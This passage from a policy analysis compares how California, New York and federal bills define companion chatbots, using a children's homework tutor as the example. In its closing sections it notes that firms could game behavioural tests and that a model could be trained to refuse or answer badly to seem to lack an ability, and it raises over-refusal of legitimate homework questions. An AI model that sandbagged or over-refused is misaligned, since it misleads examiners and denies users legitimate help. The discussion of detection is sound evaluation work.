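A bot that lapsed once in every 1,000 conversations would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 without a lapse, so 3,000 clean conversations would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. A game with 200,000 conversations a day could still have up to 200 lapses a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, so it is a poor guide to how often the bot would lapse with players who deliberately try to break its limits.

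The law's wording favours judging the finished product rather than the model, since the exemption refers to a "bot" and the main definition refers to an AI "system". If a court looked only at the model, hardly any game bot built on a general-purpose model could qualify for the exemption. The reading based on testing seems the most sensible because it requires the maker to do more than add a line to a prompt, but a bot that talks freely can still meet it. Lawmakers should still have specified the test.

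The exemption also gives makers who want to keep it a perverse incentive to have their characters change the subject from self-harm. If a player tells the blacksmith that they want to die, and it responds with sympathy and a hotline number, it has arguably discussed self-harm and so shown that it doesn't qualify for the exemption. A better rule would require every such bot to display a crisis notice, which a classifier could trigger without involving the character.

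### The homework tutor under SB 243

The tutor converses in ordinary language and has a cheerful character. If it remembers a child from one evening to the next, it can probably sustain a relationship. Whether it can meet a child's social needs is harder to decide. The firm would point to the system prompt, which tells the tutor to avoid topics other than schoolwork. A parent's lawyer would look for transcripts in which a lonely child talked about having no friends and the tutor answered at length.

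Education is not an exempt purpose. The firm might describe homework help as productivity or technical assistance, but that exemption covers only bots used solely for those purposes, and a child who confides in the tutor is also using it for another purpose.

Lawyers have noted that the definition is broad. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) points out that it focuses on what a system can do. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it may cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with fairly innocuous purposes.

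The firm should probably assume that SB 243 covers the tutor, since complying would not cost much and a product for 12-year-olds should have a crisis protocol anyway. A vague definition does limited damage when the duties are this light, but California and New York have since added heavier ones.

### Adam's Law in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), it is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and adds many duties towards children, most of which start on July 1, 2027 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

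Operators will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child's account must have long-term memory and push notifications turned off, and must limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need one before 2032. The tutor firm would therefore assess its own product for several years before it needed an independent audit.

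SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed, so the old break reminders and limits on sexual content seem to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The change affects lawsuits too, because a harmed child who sues under SB 1119 can recover actual damages but has no $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

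### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*. It requires a crisis protocol, plus a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) is much narrower than California's. It covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so the law excludes any that never asks about feelings unprompted, whether it is the tutor or a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend.

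Governor Hochul signed a second, much stricter law on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A company may not offer any of twelve listed "unsafe" features to a user until it has checked that the user isn't a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

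The law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The word "unable" raises the same problem as "cannot" in California, with much more at stake. Even the best models in Lei and colleagues' tests answered some off-topic questions, so hardly any chatbot that writes free text would qualify for the exemption if the law were read literally.

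The tutor would almost certainly have to comply, and the law forbids some things a good tutor does. The tutor may not imply that it has a professional relationship with the child or that it is an authority figure, which is awkward for a teacher. It may not ask unprompted whether a child is frustrated. If a child mentioned on Monday that they have dyslexia, the tutor probably couldn't use that fact on Tuesday, because the law bars it from using health or personal information from an earlier session. California's law is more carefully drafted, since its limit on memory doesn't apply to preferences such as educational settings.

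California's standard is also more realistic for a language model. It requires "reasonable measures", so a single lapse does not necessarily break the law. New York's standard applies to design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation. A court might decide that an accidental remark is not a design feature, and the attorney general can write rules to clarify the law. But LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

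| Law | What puts a chatbot in the category | What lets a narrow product out | The homework tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | It can meet social needs | Use only for listed purposes, or a game bot that "cannot discuss" certain topics | Probably in |
| New York, 2025 | Its design simulates a relationship in three ways at once | A design and marketing aimed mainly at efficiency, research or technical help | Probably out |
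| New York, 2026 | It gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Listed purposes, if it is "unable to respond" on other topics | In |

Lawmakers could also regulate chatbots without defining a companion category. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group, treats every chatbot as a product and protects adults as well as children. This avoids the dispute over which chatbots count as companions, but lawmakers would still have to decide which duties suit a tutoring chatbot and which suit a bank's help desk chatbot.

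### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills on children and chatbots are pending, and those that don't pass will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The House passed a child-safety package on June 29, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

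The GUARD Act would make chatbots verify users' ages. The U.S. Congress (2026) published an amended version in May, after a Senate committee had approved it. The digital-rights group EFF says the revised bill treats a system as an AI companion if it has conversations involving a user's emotional disclosures or presents a "persistent identity, persona or character". EFF welcomes the narrower wording but fears that it could still apply to customer-service systems that respond to emotion. The tutor's cheerful character might make it an AI companion under the bill. Even without the character, the tutor might become one if a child confided in it, so the firm wouldn't know the tutor's legal status until children had used it.

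Other bills focus on what the chatbot does or on what parents can control. One from Senators Kim and Husted would ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging children romantically, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The CHATBOT Act relies on parental controls. Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that it prescribes the same arrangement for every household.

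States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that these could produce a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and protects few children. The tutor is already an example of the compliance problem, because New York's two laws probably classify it differently.

### Defining a product by its stated purpose

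New York's 2025 exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for certain uses depends on the maker's purpose. An attorney general's office can easily check that purpose by reading advertisements, app-store listings and the system prompt, and a small firm can tell before launch which rules apply.

Companies could evade this definition by relabeling their products. The maker of a companion app can call it entertainment, as Character.AI has done, and a toymaker can overstate the age its toy is meant for. Officials could guard against this by considering a product's design and known uses, as the FDA does with medical devices.

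Large companies can also try to influence how laws define these categories. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in several states with an exception for web applications, which could exempt Meta and Google. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

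If the tutor firm switched to a cheaper model that strayed off topic far more often, the tutor's stated purpose and legal status would stay the same. A stated purpose is therefore a reasonable basis for imposing duties on a firm, such as protecting the children it sells to, but a poor basis for exempting the firm from duties.

### Defining a product by tested behaviour

A law could instead give lighter treatment to products that stay within their limits when tested. It might allow no more than one lapse in 1,000 ordinary conversations, including some that last an hour. Outside testers or the attorney general's staff could check this by opening accounts as a customer would, without seeing the model's weights.

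California's audits come close to this, but they mainly examine whether an operator has suitable policies and follows them. The auditor must describe the operator's own testing but doesn't have to talk to the chatbot. Requiring auditors to do so would make the audits much more useful, since tests of ChatGPT for Teens and AI toys revealed a gap between a company's rules and its product's behaviour.

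A firm could game the tests by training its product on published questions, or by giving testers a stricter version than it sells. Unpublished questions and unannounced tests through ordinary accounts would make both harder. Testers should also count the legitimate questions a product refuses, because a tutor that refuses half of all biology homework questions could easily pass a safety test.

A test result should no longer count once the product's model changes. SB 1119 treats an update as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance, and replacing the model would often do that. But the operator is the first to judge whether an update qualifies, and may not know that anything has changed. When a developer updates a rented model, the tutor's behaviour can change overnight, and SB 1119 doesn't explicitly require the supplier to warn the firm.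 The law should require suppliers to give notice and to keep the old version available while the firm retests. Automated conversations, with another model playing the child, could make retesting affordable for a small firm, although they would miss any behaviour that model fails to imitate.

Of the three definitions, this one fits a tutor or companion best because it measures what the child encounters and credits the firm for restrictions that work, even though the underlying model could do more.

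### Defining a product by what its model lacks

Under the strictest definition, a product would get lighter treatment only if the model itself lacked the ability in question. The EU takes this approach when it exempts models that can do only a narrow range of tasks. Neither the tutor firm nor a state attorney general could verify this by chatting with the product, so the developer would have to give the weights and information about the training data to a body with technical staff, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute.

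A developer could try to pass a simple test by training the model to refuse or answer badly, which looks much like lacking the ability. Examiners can tell the difference by briefly retraining the model on the forbidden subject, because a suppressed ability usually returns much sooner than a missing one can be taught. They would also need to test the whole product, since a search tool can supply material that the developer left out of training.

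This definition could work for some knowledge about weapons. It is nearly useless for AI companions, because developers can't realistically filter out flirtation or flattery. If a law required a tutor's model to be unable to flirt or flatter, no tutor built on a general-purpose model would qualify, however well it behaved.

Replacing the model would end the exemption automatically, because the finding applies to one particular set of weights. Examiners could record a digital fingerprint of the file containing those weights, and the fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single number. For a rented model, they would also need evidence that the provider's computers were running that file and not a newer one.
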